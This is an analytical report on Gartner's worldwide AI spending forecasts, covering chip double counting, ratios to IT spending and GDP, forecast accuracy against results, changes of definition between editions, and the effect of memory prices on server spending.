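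The $396 billion is probably more than the chips in the AI total. In January, Gartner used the term "AI semiconductors" to cover processors, networking components and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Subtracting all $396 billion from the January total of $2,528 billion should therefore give a safe lower bound of about $2,130 billion, a cut of 16%.

### AI as a share of IT spending

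The Next Platform calculated that AI would account for 41.5% of all IT spending in 2026, up from 31.7% in 2025, and guessed that the share would reach half in 2027. It got the 2026 figure by dividing Gartner's January total of $2.528 trillion by the $6.08 trillion that Gartner had forecast in October 2025 for all IT spending in 2026.

Gartner's AI and IT totals treat chips differently. Its published IT table has lines for data centre systems, devices, software, services, IaaS and communications services, but not for chips. The IT total counts a chip only as part of the price of the server or phone that contains it, while the AI total also counts the chip separately. If every product in the IT table became an AI product, this method would put AI spending at more than 100% of IT spending.

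Excluding chips lowers the ratio noticeably. The September AI total for 2026 is 33% of the same $6.08 trillion, or 29% without the chip line. Subtracting the full $396 billion from the January total lowers its ratio from 41.5% to 35%. Even these adjusted ratios assume that Gartner defines the other categories the same way in both forecasts, which it doesn't always do.

The Next Platform also concluded that IT spending outside AI would shrink a little every year, which again depends on subtracting the AI total from the IT total. On the January and October figures, non-AI spending falls by about $230 billion in 2026. Correcting both years with the September chip lines reduces the fall to about $170 billion, and much of that is probably existing spending relabelled as AI.

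A valid ratio would add up the AI part of each line in the IT table and divide the sum by the IT total from the same quarter. Gartner doesn't publish those parts, but the figures for servers allow a similar calculation. The $527.6 billion of AI-optimised servers in the November edition is 73% of the $722.4 billion that Software Strategies Blog reports for all servers. Both numbers describe finished machines, and both come from Gartner's forecasts for the third quarter of 2026. The 73% is a better measure of AI's share of data centre purchases than the 41.5% is of its share of IT spending as a whole.

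### AI as a share of world GDP

Gartner's total equals about 2% of world GDP, which is roughly $120 trillion a year. That ratio isn't AI's share of the world economy, because Gartner's total is a sum of sales and GDP counts only value added. If the four firms in the worked example were the whole economy, GDP would be $200,000 and "AI spending" would be 255% of it.

The example exaggerates the mismatch because its server wears out within a year. When a company buys a machine that will last longer, national statisticians treat the purchase as investment and don't subtract it from the company's value added. With a longer-lasting server, the chain would add $300,000 to GDP over the server's life ($100,000 for the server and $200,000 for the software), while gross sales would still be $510,000. GDP therefore normally includes both a server and the software that later runs on it, but it doesn't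 count the chip separately from the server, because the chip is an input that the server maker uses up.

AI's true share of GDP could be above or below 2%. Double counting inflates Gartner's total, but the total leaves out things that GDP includes, such as the construction of data centres and the work of a bank's own machine-learning engineers. Gartner's releases don't show which effect is larger.

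To calculate AI's actual share of GDP, an economist would need the value added by AI work in each firm, which is the firm's AI sales minus what it paid other firms for inputs. For a company like Microsoft, the economist would also have to decide how much of an office subscription counts as AI. A cruder method is to compare AI sales with gross output, the national-accounts measure that also includes what firms sell to each other. Gross output is much larger than GDP, so AI's share would be well below 2%.

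## How does Gartner make its forecasts, and how accurate have they been?

Gartner starts from a database of vendors' sales and projects them forward using assumptions about each market. Its AI spending forecast is too new to have much of a record, but it forecasts all IT spending in a similar way, and those forecasts can be checked against results. In January 2025, Gartner expected IT spending to grow by 9.8% that year, close to its current estimate of 10.7%. But it expected spending on data centre systems (servers, storage and network equipment) to grow by 23.2%, and that spending grew by 51.6%. AI affects this part of the IT forecast most. Gartner's first forecast for 2026 was further off.

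### From sales records to a forecast

Gartner says its analysts forecast a market by building a separate model for each segment. They identify the main influences on the segment and make an assumption about each one. They base these assumptions on Gartner's own research, published material, clients' questions and a network of industry contacts. A standard forecast covers two past years and five future ones.

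Gartner bases its figures for past years on the sales of more than a thousand vendors. These figures are probably the most reliable part of its work, since many large vendors publish their revenue. They still require judgement, because a server maker's accounts may not separate AI servers from ordinary ones, in which case Gartner has to estimate the split.

Gartner's forecasts for future years depend on its assumptions. O'Connell's client report on AI servers forecasts both the number of servers and the money spent on them, which suggests that Gartner multiplies the number sold by an average price. If an analyst expects buyers to purchase 20% more servers at unchanged prices, the forecast is 20% growth in spending. If the analyst is right about the number of servers but the price rises by 25%, spending grows by 50%.

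Prices have recently mattered a lot in Gartner's forecasts. In October 2026 Gartner said that demand from data centres had more than doubled the price of memory in 12 months, according to 凤凰网's *全球IT支出明年首破7万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report on the forecast. Gartner assumed that this inflation would last through 2027 and that hardware prices would then settle. It also assumed that the higher prices would hold back demand because some buyers would find them hard to afford.

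The public sees each quarterly update late. In 2025 and 2026, Gartner published its IT releases between two and five weeks after a quarter had ended. The release of 21 January 2025, for example, refers clients to a report labelled 4Q24, and the release of 22 October 2025 refers them to one labelled 3Q25. The AI forecast can take longer, as the November 2026 edition used third-quarter figures. Some of the underlying work must be older. *The business of expectations* (Pollock and Williams, 2010) quotes a senior Gartner analyst who said that anything he wrote took 42 days "to get it out the door". The process may be faster now. Gartner says it cut the production time of its recurring flagship reports by 75% in 2025, but it doesn't say whether these include the forecasts.

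Between October 2025 and February 2026, Gartner raised its forecast for 2026 growth in data centre spending from 19% to 31.7%.

### What outsiders can't check

Gartner gives the full forecast only to paying clients. Its public releases leave out the list of vendors, the share of each market those vendors' sales cover, and the numbers behind its assumptions.

The releases don't give an error range either. Readers of the January 2026 table can't tell whether Gartner would be surprised by spending of $2.2 trillion or $3 trillion, or whether it considers its $3.1 billion forecast for AI data as reliable as its $589 billion forecast for AI services.

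Gartner also revises its figures for past years, sometimes by a lot. In January 2025 it estimated worldwide spending on communications services in 2024 at $1,372 billion, but in July 2025 it lowered that figure to $1,256 billion. Gartner gave no reason in the release. Exchange rates or a new definition of the category could account for some of the change. Anyone comparing old and new totals could mistake this revision of more than $115 billion for a forecasting error.

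The releases also don't make it easy to see how a forecast has changed. When Gartner announced in July 2025 that IT spending would grow by 7.9% that year, it didn't mention that it had forecast 9.8% in January. In July 2026, Gartner said it had raised the total but didn't give the earlier figure.

Gartner keeps a public list of corrections to its client documents. In *Corrections 2025* (2025), for example, Gartner reports that it accidentally left a company out of a ranking of logistics companies. The list helps readers catch such mistakes, but a forecast without them can still turn out badly wrong.

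### Who pays for the forecasts?

Gartner sells to both technology vendors and technology buyers. At the end of 2024, vendors' subscriptions were worth somewhat less than $1.3 billion a year, out of a total of $5.26 billion, based on figures in Gartner's *2024 Annual Report*.

Gartner would like that income to grow, and it can sell more to AI vendors if they prosper. According to Spotlight AR's *Gartner Q3 2025 Earnings Recap*, Gartner's leadership said that growth in vendor spending would help return the company to double-digit growth. Gartner's 2025 annual report calls AI "a long-term growth runway".

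Vendors supply some of the information behind Gartner's forecasts, and Gartner says clients use the forecasts to check their own internal ones. A server maker could tell Gartner that demand looks strong, see Gartner raise its forecast, and take the new number as independent confirmation. It isn't clear how often this happens, but the possibility makes agreement between a vendor's plans and Gartner's forecast weaker evidence than it seems.

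Some people in the industry think market forecasts in general run too high. Influencer Relations' *IT market forecasting is dangerously broken* cites Chad Huston, who forecasts the IT services market and sorted service companies into ten groups by their financial results. No group was growing by more than 5% a year, but some analyst firms were still forecasting growth of about 7% for the whole sector. The article doesn't establish that Gartner was one of those firms.

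Clients pay for accuracy and can leave if they don't get it, which puts some pressure on Gartner to forecast well. But that pressure works slowly, because clients have to notice a bad forecast before they can object, and many are committed for more than a year. Nearly three quarters of Gartner's research contracts at the end of 2024 ran for longer than that, according to its *Form 10-K*, the annual filing it makes to the US securities regulator.

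Gartner also publishes plenty of bad news about AI. Lovelock said in ITPro's *Generative AI enthusiasm continues to beat out business uncertainty* that AI projects were "one of the big problems in 2025", and that in 2024 many had failed and many others were "getting canceled before they could fail". In 2026 Gartner warned that much of the new AI infrastructure might never earn back its cost. These warnings are not very strong evidence of independence, because worried clients need advice as much as excited ones do. Gartner's forecast cut in July 2025 is better evidence. In the middle of the AI boom, it lowered its growth forecast for all IT spending by almost two percentage points because businesses were delaying new purchases.

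### What researchers have found about industry analysts

Neil Pollock and Robin Williams, University of Edinburgh researchers who study the technology business, have done much of the academic work on Gartner. For their 2010 paper they followed an English council for almost a year as it chose a software system, watched Gartner put together one of its rankings, and went to conferences where its analysts spoke. They call Gartner a "promissory organisation", meaning a firm that routinely produces claims about the future, and they found that some of its claims have far more influence than others.

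Gartner decides what a type of product is called and which suppliers belong to it. When a council favoured a supplier that Gartner's analysts had never heard of, Gartner advised against the purchase. The supplier protested that its product didn't fit Gartner's categories. Another Gartner analyst then met the company, was impressed, and told the council not to read too much into its being unknown, but the council still dropped the supplier.

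Pollock (2012) makes the same point more generally in *Why IT Vendors Should Take Industry Analysts (More) Seriously*, arguing that one common way analysts shape a technology market is by proposing names and definitions. In the AI forecast, for example, Gartner's decision to count the full price of a phone with a neural processor as AI spending affects the total more than most of its growth assumptions, and many people who repeat the total never see that decision.

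Gartner's rankings of suppliers were also very influential, but people disputed them. The best known is the Magic Quadrant, which places companies on a two-by-two chart. Pollock and Williams heard several accusations of bias. In the one they quote, a manager at a software company complained that an analyst had marked the company down, and that proving him wrong "in every single sentence" had only made him more negative. This complaint runs counter to the suspicion that Gartner flatters vendors. Gartner defended the rankings by citing its review process. At least two colleagues and the head of the research area check a document before a team manager sees it, and as many as 17 people might review a controversial one.

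Gartner hardly defended its broad predictions about the future at all. At one conference, an analyst reviewed his old slides in front of more than 200 people. In 1996 he had predicted that distance learning would be a mainstream activity on 80% of campuses by 2001. When he asked who thought that had happened, even by the time of the conference, very few people raised their hands. The audience laughed when he reached a prediction about an online university that had mostly disappointed. Pollock and Williams concluded that such failures seemed to do little damage to Gartner's reputation.

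They didn't study spending forecasts, which seem to fall between the rankings and the conference predictions. A spending forecast takes real research, and clients use it. But it doesn't help or hurt any individual supplier, so nobody has a strong reason to contest it, and a new edition replaces it within about three months.

*The business of expectations* also considers whether predictions can make themselves come true. Moore's law is the standard example. Chip companies believed that chips would keep improving at a steady pace and invested accordingly, which helped make it happen. Pollock and Williams are wary of applying this too freely, because many widely shared predictions fail. With AI infrastructure, the hyperscalers spent far more than Gartner had forecast, so its forecasts can't have determined how fast spending grew.

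Later work has been fairly sympathetic to the analysts. *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype*, a chapter in an academic book on technology hype, describes analysts pressing vendors to justify their projections and tone down their claims. It acknowledges that analysts can't verify a claim about the future, only judge how plausible it is. According to a review published by the LSE of their 2016 book, Pollock and Williams think critics dismissed much of Gartner's work without trying to understand how Gartner produced it. None of this research tests whether the forecasts were right.

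### The forecast for 2025

In January 2025 Gartner forecast that the world would spend $5,618 billion on IT that year. By July 2026 it put the figure at $5,577 billion, so the forecast was 0.7% too high. For data centre systems it had forecast $406 billion, which was 20% below the later figure of $506 billion.

The restated communications figures make the forecast for the total look slightly more accurate than it was. Comparing the increase Gartner expected in each line with the increase it later reported is fairer, because this removes most of the effect of changes to the 2024 figures. The differences below were calculated before rounding.

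| Part of IT spending | Rise in 2025 forecast in January 2025 ($bn) | Rise in 2025 reported by July 2026 ($bn) | Difference ($bn) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Data centre systems | 76 | 173 | +96 |
| Devices | 76 | 69 | −7 |
| Software | 155 | 156 | +1 |
| IT services, including IaaS | 143 | 99 | −44 |
| Communications services | 52 | 40 | −12 |
| **All IT** | **503** | **537** | **+34** |

Spending on data centre systems rose by more than twice as much as Gartner had expected. Spending in all other categories combined rose by $62 billion less than expected, which offset most of that error in the total. Gartner's software forecast was almost exactly right. Spending on services fell well short of its forecast, which fits the complaint that forecasters are too optimistic about that market.

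Most of the data centre error came from AI servers. Gartner forecast in January 2025 that spending on them would reach $202 billion that year, but its January 2026 release implies about $288 billion, which is $86 billion more. In October 2024, Gartner had also expected sales of all servers to reach $332 billion by 2028. They passed that three years early, reaching $386.5 billion in 2025, according to the dataset that Software Strategies Blog used.

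Gartner did better on the shift from traditional servers to AI servers. In July 2025, it expected spending on AI servers to be three times spending on traditional servers by 2027. In its latest figures, the ratio is already about 2.7 in 2026.

Gartner's July 2025 forecast for total spending was less accurate than its January one. Lovelock described an "uncertainty pause" in which companies kept their budgets but put off new spending, and Gartner cut expected growth to 7.9%. The pause began to lift in the third quarter, and in October Gartner raised its growth forecast to 10%, slightly above the January figure. For data centre systems, the July forecast of 42.4% growth was an improvement, but it was still $31 billion too low even though half the year had passed.

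All these "results" are Gartner's own estimates, made with the same database and definitions as its forecasts. They show whether Gartner's later estimates match its earlier forecasts. If Gartner consistently missed some group of sales, both the forecast and the result would be too low, and comparing them wouldn't reveal the error.

### The forecast for 2026

Gartner's forecasts for the two years are below, in order of release. The last row for 2025 is the estimate Gartner made after the year had ended.

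| Year | Release | Growth in all IT spending | Growth in data centre systems |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 2025 | October 2024 | 9.3% | about 15% |
| 2025 | January 2025 | 9.8% | 23.2% |
| 2025 | July 2025 | 7.9% | 42.4% |
| 2025 | October 2025 | 10.0% | 46.8% |
| 2025 | July 2026 | 10.7% | 51.6% |
| 2026 | October 2025 | 9.8% | 19.0% |
| 2026 | February 2026 | 10.8% | 31.7% |
| 2026 | April 2026 | 13.5% | 55.8% |
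| 2026 | July 2026 | 14.2% | 62.5% |
| 2026 | October 2026 | about 14.6% | about 74% |

The October 2026 growth rates are calculated from other figures. *IT spend will breach $7trn for the first time in 2027* (Gibson, 2026) reported that Gartner expected IT spending to reach $7.35 trillion in 2027, up 15%. The growth rates for each category in 凤凰网's report imply spending of about $6.39 trillion in 2026, including $878 billion for data centre systems. Comparing these amounts with Gartner's July figures for 2025 gives the growth in 2026.

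The total was further off this time. Over a year, Gartner raised its 2026 forecast by about $307 billion, of which $296 billion was for data centre systems. Its forecast for the rest of IT, about $5.5 trillion, changed by only 0.2%. Gartner seems to be good at forecasting markets that change slowly. Data centres were 9% of IT spending in 2025, small enough for errors elsewhere to offset most of the error in the data centre forecast, but their share had grown to nearly 14% by 2026.

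Every revision to data centre growth in the table is upward. If a forecaster uses all available information, revisions should be downward about as often as upward, because anything predictable about the next revision should already be in the forecast. The revisions here aren't independent, since the same boom contributed to all of them. Still, a reader in early 2026 could reasonably have guessed that the next figure would be higher, and that guess would have been correct three times in a row.

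In both years Gartner first assumed that the boom would slow. In October 2024 it wrote that data centre spending would not jump as much in 2025 as it had in 2024. A year later it expected spending to rise by $93 billion in 2026, after rising by $156 billion in 2025, and Lovelock said that shortages were limiting the growth in demand for servers. Gartner now expects a rise of about $372 billion in 2026, four times its earlier forecast.

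Simply assuming that data centre spending would grow as fast as it had the year before would have given better forecasts than Gartner's. Applied to the January 2025 figures, this rule gives $459 billion for 2025, which is 9% too low, while Gartner's forecast was 20% too low. Applied in October 2025, it gives $719 billion for 2026, which is 18% below Gartner's latest figure, while Gartner's forecast at the time was 34% below it. The comparison favours the rule because it works well in the middle of a boom. It would fail badly in the year the boom ended, a possibility Gartner was at least trying to allow for.

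Some of the 2026 error concerns prices rather than the amount of equipment, though Gartner's public figures don't separate the two. Memory that costs twice as much makes every server more expensive, so a forecaster might have predicted the number of servers quite well and still have been far too low in dollars. Gartner's April release, which raised its forecast for data centre growth to 55.8%, named both AI infrastructure and "advanced memory" as sources of the new momentum (Gartner, 2026).

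The record also makes it hard to argue that Gartner inflates its numbers to please vendors. AI suppliers would most want a high forecast for data centre spending, and Gartner's forecasts for it were too low every time. Commercial interests could still affect what Gartner counts as AI, which these comparisons don't test.

Gartner's record on data centre spending is more relevant to its AI total than its record on IT as a whole, because AI infrastructure makes up 54% of the $2.53 trillion. If Gartner's January 2026 forecast for AI infrastructure were as far off as its January 2025 forecast for data centre systems, infrastructure spending would be about 25% higher than forecast and the total about 13% higher. That probably overstates the risk, because AI infrastructure includes phones and PCs, and Gartner's device forecasts have been much more accurate. By November, Gartner had raised its AI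 total for 2026 by about 9%.

### Has anyone else kept score?

There seems to be no independent study that checks Gartner's spending forecasts against results over many years, partly because access is limited. The *Appendix Research Design and Methods* of the book on hype describes the analysts' world as largely closed to outsiders, and says academics have mostly ignored it or thought it too peripheral to study. A proper test would need the old client reports, with all their categories and restatements, which cost money.

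An article on DevX, a site for software developers, complained that analyst firms rarely compare their predictions with what happened. Some make the comparison privately. Renee Murphy, an analyst at Gartner's competitor Forrester, told Tech Monitor that Forrester reviews the accuracy of its security and risk predictions every year.

Nucleus Research, a Gartner competitor, wrote in its *Tech Predictions Accuracy Challenge* that it had yet to see a track record from Gartner, IDC or Forrester. It reported that 94.2% of its own 120 predictions over 12 years were correct. Nucleus scored its own predictions, and the result depends on how bold they were. The score is also of little use for judging market forecasts, which are better measured by how far they were from the actual figure.

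The surviving evidence from earlier booms is mostly a collection of embarrassing examples. Information Age's *The Tech Sector Analysts* lists some "dodgy forecasts" for online trade between businesses, made around the time of the dot-com boom. Giga expected $4.4 trillion by 2004 and Jupiter $6.3 trillion by 2005. Gartner's forecast was the highest, at $7.29 trillion by 2004. Information Age compared these with US GDP of $10.1 trillion in 2001, which is a little unfair, since sales between businesses count the same goods several times and GDP doesn't. But the example is a reason not to assume that Gartner always errs on the low side. Its forecasts for 2025 and 2026 were too low because it expected spending to slow and spending kept accelerating, but expecting a slowdown in 2000 would have made its forecast more accurate.

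## How and why did the forecast change between September 2025 and November 2026?

Gartner raised its 2026 forecast four times, from $2.02 trillion in September 2025 to $2.75 trillion in November 2026. About 70% of the increase came in January 2026, and most of that probably came from counting more things as AI spending. The later increases came mostly from AI infrastructure. Gartner expected companies to buy more AI servers than it had thought, and to pay more for each one because memory chips had become so expensive.

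### The five editions

The totals below are in billions of dollars.

| Edition | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | Growth in 2026 | Growth in 2027 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| September 2025 | 1,479 | 2,023 | not published | 36.8% | not published |
| January 2026 | 1,757 | 2,528 | 3,337 | 43.9% | 32.0% |
| May 2026 | 1,765 | 2,596 | 3,493 | 47.1% | 34.6% |
| September 2026 | about 1,787 | about 2,670 | about 3,630 | 49.5% | about 36% |
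| November 2026 | not published | 2,746 | 4,050 | about 54% | 47.5% |

The September 2026 figures are derived from Software Strategies Blog's account of a Gartner client report. News reports such as IANS's *Global AI spending to surge by 49.5 pc this year* (2026) gave the total as $2.7 trillion, which is too rounded to compare with the other editions. Gartner had sent the report to clients on 24 July, nearly eight weeks before the press release. The November row uses the table printed by IT之家. Gartner left 2025 out of that table, so the 54% is calculated using its September figure for 2025, which may have changed since.

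After January, Gartner raised the 2026 total by $68 billion, then $75 billion, then about $75 billion again. It raised the 2027 total by more: roughly $150 billion in each of the May and September editions, and about $420 billion in November. Forecasts for the current year change less because, as Software Strategies Blog points out, buyers have already placed orders and told investors what they plan to spend.

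### Counting more things in January

The January edition uses different categories from the September 2025 one, so the table below regroups the lines from both. September's servers, chips, rented capacity, phones and PCs are under infrastructure, and January's cybersecurity, data and platform lines are under software. The table shows how much Gartner added to each group, in billions of dollars.

| Group | Added to 2025 | Added to 2026 |
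|---|---:|---:|
| AI services | 156.9 | 264.0 |
| AI infrastructure | 81.3 | 193.7 |
| AI software, including security, data and platforms | 40.1 | 46.9 |
| AI models | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| **Total** | **278.5** | **505.2** |

Some of the $278.5 billion added to the 2025 figure could reflect a better outlook, since more than three months of the year remained in September. But Gartner also raised its figure for 2024, which had already ended. Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner 4Q25* (2026) reports from the client version of the January forecast that infrastructure spending in 2024 was $624.8 billion, or 54.6% of the total. That puts the 2024 total at about $1,144 billion, up from $988 billion in the September edition.

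Greater optimism can't explain a higher figure for a year that has already ended. Late sales data can change the figure, but rarely by 16%. Most of the extra $156 billion must therefore come from a wider definition of AI spending or a new way of deciding how much of a sale counts as AI.

Roughly 63% of the $505 billion that Gartner added to its 2026 forecast in January came from the higher 2024 figure. In September 2025, Gartner expected AI spending to grow 2.05-fold between 2024 and 2026. Applied to the new 2024 figure, the same growth gives $2,343 billion for 2026, which is $320 billion more than the September forecast. The other $185 billion comes from faster expected growth.

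Even the faster growth seems to be partly a result of how Gartner defines AI services, which it divides into direct and indirect. Direct services are projects whose purpose is AI, such as building a model that prices insurance. Indirect services are projects that include AI but have another main purpose, such as when a consultancy installs a new accounting system and sets up its AI features. Lovelock told CIO Dive in February that demand had moved to "business projects that include AI".

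According to Software Strategies Blog, Gartner expects direct services to grow by 15.7% a year from 2025 to 2030 and indirect services by 34.5%, bringing the category to $1.25 trillion in 2030. At those rates, direct services would grow to 2.07 times their 2025 level and indirect services to 4.40 times theirs. If the two came to $436 billion in 2025, as in the May edition, direct services must have been about $287 billion that year and indirect services about $149 billion for the total to reach $1.25 trillion in 2030.

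Those amounts are very close to the $283 billion at which Gartner put all AI services in 2025 in its September forecast, and the $157 billion it added in January. The growth rates match too, since in September Gartner had expected services to grow by 15% in 2026. This could be a coincidence, because the calculation mixes editions and Gartner hasn't publicly explained the change. More likely, the September line covered direct services and Gartner added the indirect ones in January. An accounting project that would have gone ahead anyway can now add to the AI total, much as a phone does once it has a neural processor.

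If that is right, the wider definition also accounts for nearly all of the $264 billion added to the 2026 services forecast. Direct services growing at 15.7% would reach about $333 billion that year, close to the $325 billion Gartner had forecast for the whole category.

In software, Gartner replaced two broad categories with one for AI software and several smaller ones. For 2025, the AI software category was $15 billion lower than the two old categories combined, while the smaller ones totaled $55 billion. Gartner probably moved some products from the old categories to the smaller ones, but the software total still rose by about $40 billion because of new items or higher estimates.

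Gartner's outlook clearly did change for infrastructure. It had expected spending on AI-optimised servers to grow by 23% in 2026, and in January it raised that to 49%. The faster growth alone adds about $75 billion to the forecast. Server sales in 2025 were also running ahead of expectations, and in October 2025 Gartner had already raised its forecast for data centre spending that year. But some of the infrastructure increase again seems to come from a change in definition. Gartner raised its figure for 2024 infrastructure spending by $43 billion, and the network equipment it now lists in this category had no line in the September table.

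Gartner's headline total for 2026 rose 25% between September 2025 and January 2026, but probably less than half of that increase reflects a change in outlook. Comparisons that start from the January edition are much safer because Gartner has made only one known change to its categories since then.

### Where the later increases came from

This table compares the January and November editions, in billions of dollars. The November figures are rounded to the nearest billion, so the changes don't add up exactly.

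| Category | 2026, January edition | 2026, November edition | Change for 2026 | Change for 2027 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AI infrastructure | 1,366 | 1,563 | +197 | +649 |
| AI agents and assistants | no line | 30 | +30 | +67 |
| AI software | 452 | 458 | +6 | +13 |
| AI models | 26 | 28 | +2 | +8 |
| AI application development platforms | 8 | 10 | +2 | +1 |
| AI cybersecurity | 51 | 51 | 0 | 0 |
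| AI data | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| AI platforms for data science and machine learning | 31 | 26 | −5 | −9 |
| AI services | 589 | 576 | −13 | −15 |
| **Total** | **2,528** | **2,746** | **+218** | **+713** |

Infrastructure makes up 90% of the increase for 2026 and 91% for 2027. About half of the 2026 infrastructure increase is for AI-optimised servers, for which the forecast rose from roughly $430 billion in January to $527.6 billion in November. The rest is spread over chips, rented capacity, network equipment and devices, but Gartner hasn't published the split. Some of it is probably the chips inside those extra servers, which Gartner counts twice.

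The server forecast changed most in the later years. In the July 2026 client report, Gartner forecast that spending on AI-optimised servers would reach $981.7 billion in 2030, according to Software Strategies Blog. In November, Gartner forecast almost as much, $957.2 billion, for 2027.

Gartner also changed its forecast for 2027. In January 2026 it expected infrastructure's share of AI spending to fall slightly, to 52%, as software and services caught up. By November it expected that share to rise to 59%. The September forecast was still closer to January's, with infrastructure spending growing by about a third in 2027, compared with 53% in the November forecast.

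The $30 billion for agents and assistants comes at least partly from another change of definition. An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, while an assistant mostly answers requests. In September 2026, as Gibson reported, Gartner moved "cross-functional" agents and assistants, which work across software from several suppliers, out of AI software and into their own category. That move doesn't change the total, but Gartner also began counting agents and assistants for consumers, which raises it.

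Adding consumer products raised the 2026 forecast by at most $30 billion, the size of the whole category, and probably by most of that amount. The figures on Software Strategies Blog imply that between May and September Gartner raised its estimate of 2025 spending outside infrastructure by about $15 billion, even though it cut its 2025 figures for models and for data science platforms. Since 2025 was long over, the most likely explanation is that Gartner had begun counting paid consumer chatbots. Excluding all $30 billion would reduce the January-to-November increase to about $188 billion.

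Agents make up very little of the new category so far. The client report's 2026 figures are $347 million for cross-functional agents and $27 million for consumer agents. Nearly all of the rest must be assistants.

The services forecast fell slightly because, Lovelock said in September, businesses were hiring service providers less often to manage whole transformations and more often for small projects that use AI features in software they already had. Software Strategies Blog reports that Gartner lowered the services forecast for every year up to 2030, by $80.7 billion in all.

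In May, Gartner published the same cybersecurity figures for 2025, 2026 and 2027 as in January, to the nearest million dollars, and the rounded November figures match them. Software Strategies Blog takes this as a sign of Gartner's conviction. A simpler explanation is that nobody had updated the figures, since a new estimate of a market that doubles in a year would be unlikely to come out the same to the million.

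Growth rates are a poor guide to Gartner's revisions, as its forecast for spending on AI models shows. In May, Gartner raised its 2026 growth forecast for this category to 110%, which added $6 billion to 2026 spending. In September it raised the rate again, to 117%, but figures it had published in July show that it had cut its 2026 spending forecast from $32.6 billion to $28.3 billion. The growth rate rose only because Gartner had also cut its estimate for 2025, from $15.5 billion to $13.0 billion. The September release would have given readers the mistaken impression that the outlook for models had improved.

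### More inference and heavier training

Lovelock said in November that Gartner had raised its infrastructure forecast because users were scaling up inference faster than the firm had anticipated and training was taking more and more computing power.

Inference, the running of trained models, needs more computing power as more people use the models and each person uses them more. Agents add to this demand because one request can set off many steps, each of which calls the model again. Gartner had made that argument in May, when it expected businesses to use agents for multi-stage work. Training, which developers do before releasing a model, takes more computing power if they use more data, build a larger model or train it for longer.

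Both reasons concern the number of servers that companies need. Shepherd (2026), in *AI infrastructure spending to top $2 trillion next year*, reported that they would push up the cost of AI servers, along with memory prices. More inference requires companies to buy more servers, whereas expensive memory raises the price of each server.

The public figures give only limited support for the claim about inference. If customers were using models much more than expected, they would probably spend more on them, but Gartner's forecast for AI models in 2026 was only about $2 billion higher in November than in January, and below its May level. Usage could still have grown without raising that forecast. Gartner says customers are pressing model providers for cheaper models, so they may be getting more use out of each dollar. Many people also use AI through ordinary software, and Gartner counts what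 they pay under AI software. But the forecast for AI software rose by only $6 billion, or by $36 billion with agents and assistants included.

Another explanation, which Gartner has more or less given, is that companies are building for demand they expect later. In May, Gartner wrote that cloud companies were adding capacity "in anticipation of the workloads" that models and agents would create, and in September Lovelock again referred to "anticipated future workloads". According to Software Strategies Blog, the July client report attributes the continued buying to hyperscalers' belief that models will keep improving through 2030. In November, Gartner also named neoclouds, younger companies whose main business is renting out AI computing capacity, among those driving the growth. So the higher forecast is good evidence that these companies plan to buy more servers, but weaker evidence that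 use of their existing servers has already exceeded Gartner's expectations.

### How memory prices raise spending

Memory chips hold the data a processor is working on. Every server, phone and PC needs them, so the recent doubling of their price has made all of this hardware more expensive.

Suppose a cloud company plans to buy 1,000 servers for $100,000 each, and $20,000 of that price is for memory. If the price of memory doubles and the server maker passes on the increase, each server costs $120,000. The company now spends $120 million instead of $100 million, and a forecaster records growth of 20%, but the company gets no extra computing power. If it keeps to its original budget, it can buy only 833 servers, so it adds a sixth less capacity for the same spending.

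The effect of higher memory prices on total spending depends on how buyers react. Gartner calls demand for AI infrastructure "inelastic" to memory prices, meaning that buyers hardly cut back when prices rise. If so, nearly the whole price increase adds to total spending.

Buyers of phones and PCs respond differently to more expensive memory, which Lovelock told Computer Weekly was raising average prices and "discouraging device replacements". In September 2026 Gartner cut its forecast for that year's spending on all devices by $20.8 billion and, according to Software Strategies Blog, blamed memory prices. Higher prices per device didn't make up for the fall in the number sold. Gartner's AI total includes many of these phones and PCs, so expensive memory probably reduces one part of the total while increasing another.

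### How much of the increase is memory?

There are a few ways to estimate how much of the increase in the server forecast came from higher prices.

Gartner raised its 2026 forecast for AI-optimised servers by 23%, from about $430 billion to $527.6 billion. A doubling of memory prices would explain the whole increase only if memory made up 23% of the price of a server in the January forecast. If memory made up 10%, the doubling would explain a little under half. Both calculations assume that the January forecast included none of the price increase. It probably included some, since by early February Gartner was already warning that memory prices would slow sales of devices.

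Microsoft's management said that about $25 billion of its planned capital expenditure reflected higher component prices rather than new capacity, according to Software Strategies Blog. The blog gives the plan for 2026 as $175 billion to $190 billion, so higher prices make up 13% to 14% of it. The same share of Gartner's $527.6 billion for AI-optimised servers would be about $70 billion to $75 billion, or roughly three quarters of the increase since January.

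That comparison gives too high a figure if Gartner had already allowed in January for part of the price increase, or if much of Microsoft's extra cost came from components other than memory. It gives too low a figure if the extra cost is concentrated in servers, because capital expenditure also includes land and buildings.

Spending on ordinary servers provides some indirect evidence that higher memory prices explain part of the growth. Based on server totals from Software Strategies Blog, it nearly doubles, from about $98 billion in 2025 to $195 billion in 2026, while spending on AI-optimised servers grows by about 83%. If demand for AI computing were the only cause, spending on AI servers should grow much faster than spending on ordinary ones. A rising cost shared by both kinds of server would explain why it doesn't, and Gartner names memory as that cost. AI could also be increasing demand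 for ordinary servers, because agents search databases and run programs on them, so the whole increase can't be attributed to price.

These estimates suggest that higher prices account for tens of billions of the $98 billion added to the forecast for AI-optimised servers in 2026, and possibly for more than half. Their share of the $218 billion added to the total AI forecast is harder to judge, because Gartner hasn't said how much it changed its forecasts for AI chips and devices.

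Prices can explain much less of the forecast for 2027. Gartner expects spending on AI-optimised servers to rise by 81% that year. Even if memory made up a third of the price of a server in 2026, memory prices would have to more than triple in 2027 to produce that growth if companies bought no more servers than the year before. Gartner has published nothing to suggest another increase on that scale. Most of the growth would have to come from companies buying more servers, or more powerful ones.

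Conversely, if memory became cheaper after 2027, Gartner's total could show a slowdown even if cloud companies kept adding servers at the same pace, because each server would cost less.

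## Who is spending the money, and do company accounts support the figures?

Technology companies buy most of the world's AI servers and chips, but these make up only a little over a third of Gartner's total. Most of the rest is phones, PCs, and software and services for businesses. Company accounts support Gartner's figure of $528 billion for AI-optimised servers in 2026. Its $28 billion for generative AI models is too low to be a measure of what AI developers earn, because Anthropic alone took in more than that by the end of September. The accounts also suggest that Gartner's $42 billion for rented AI capacity is too low or covers only part of the market.

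### Dividing the total by buyer

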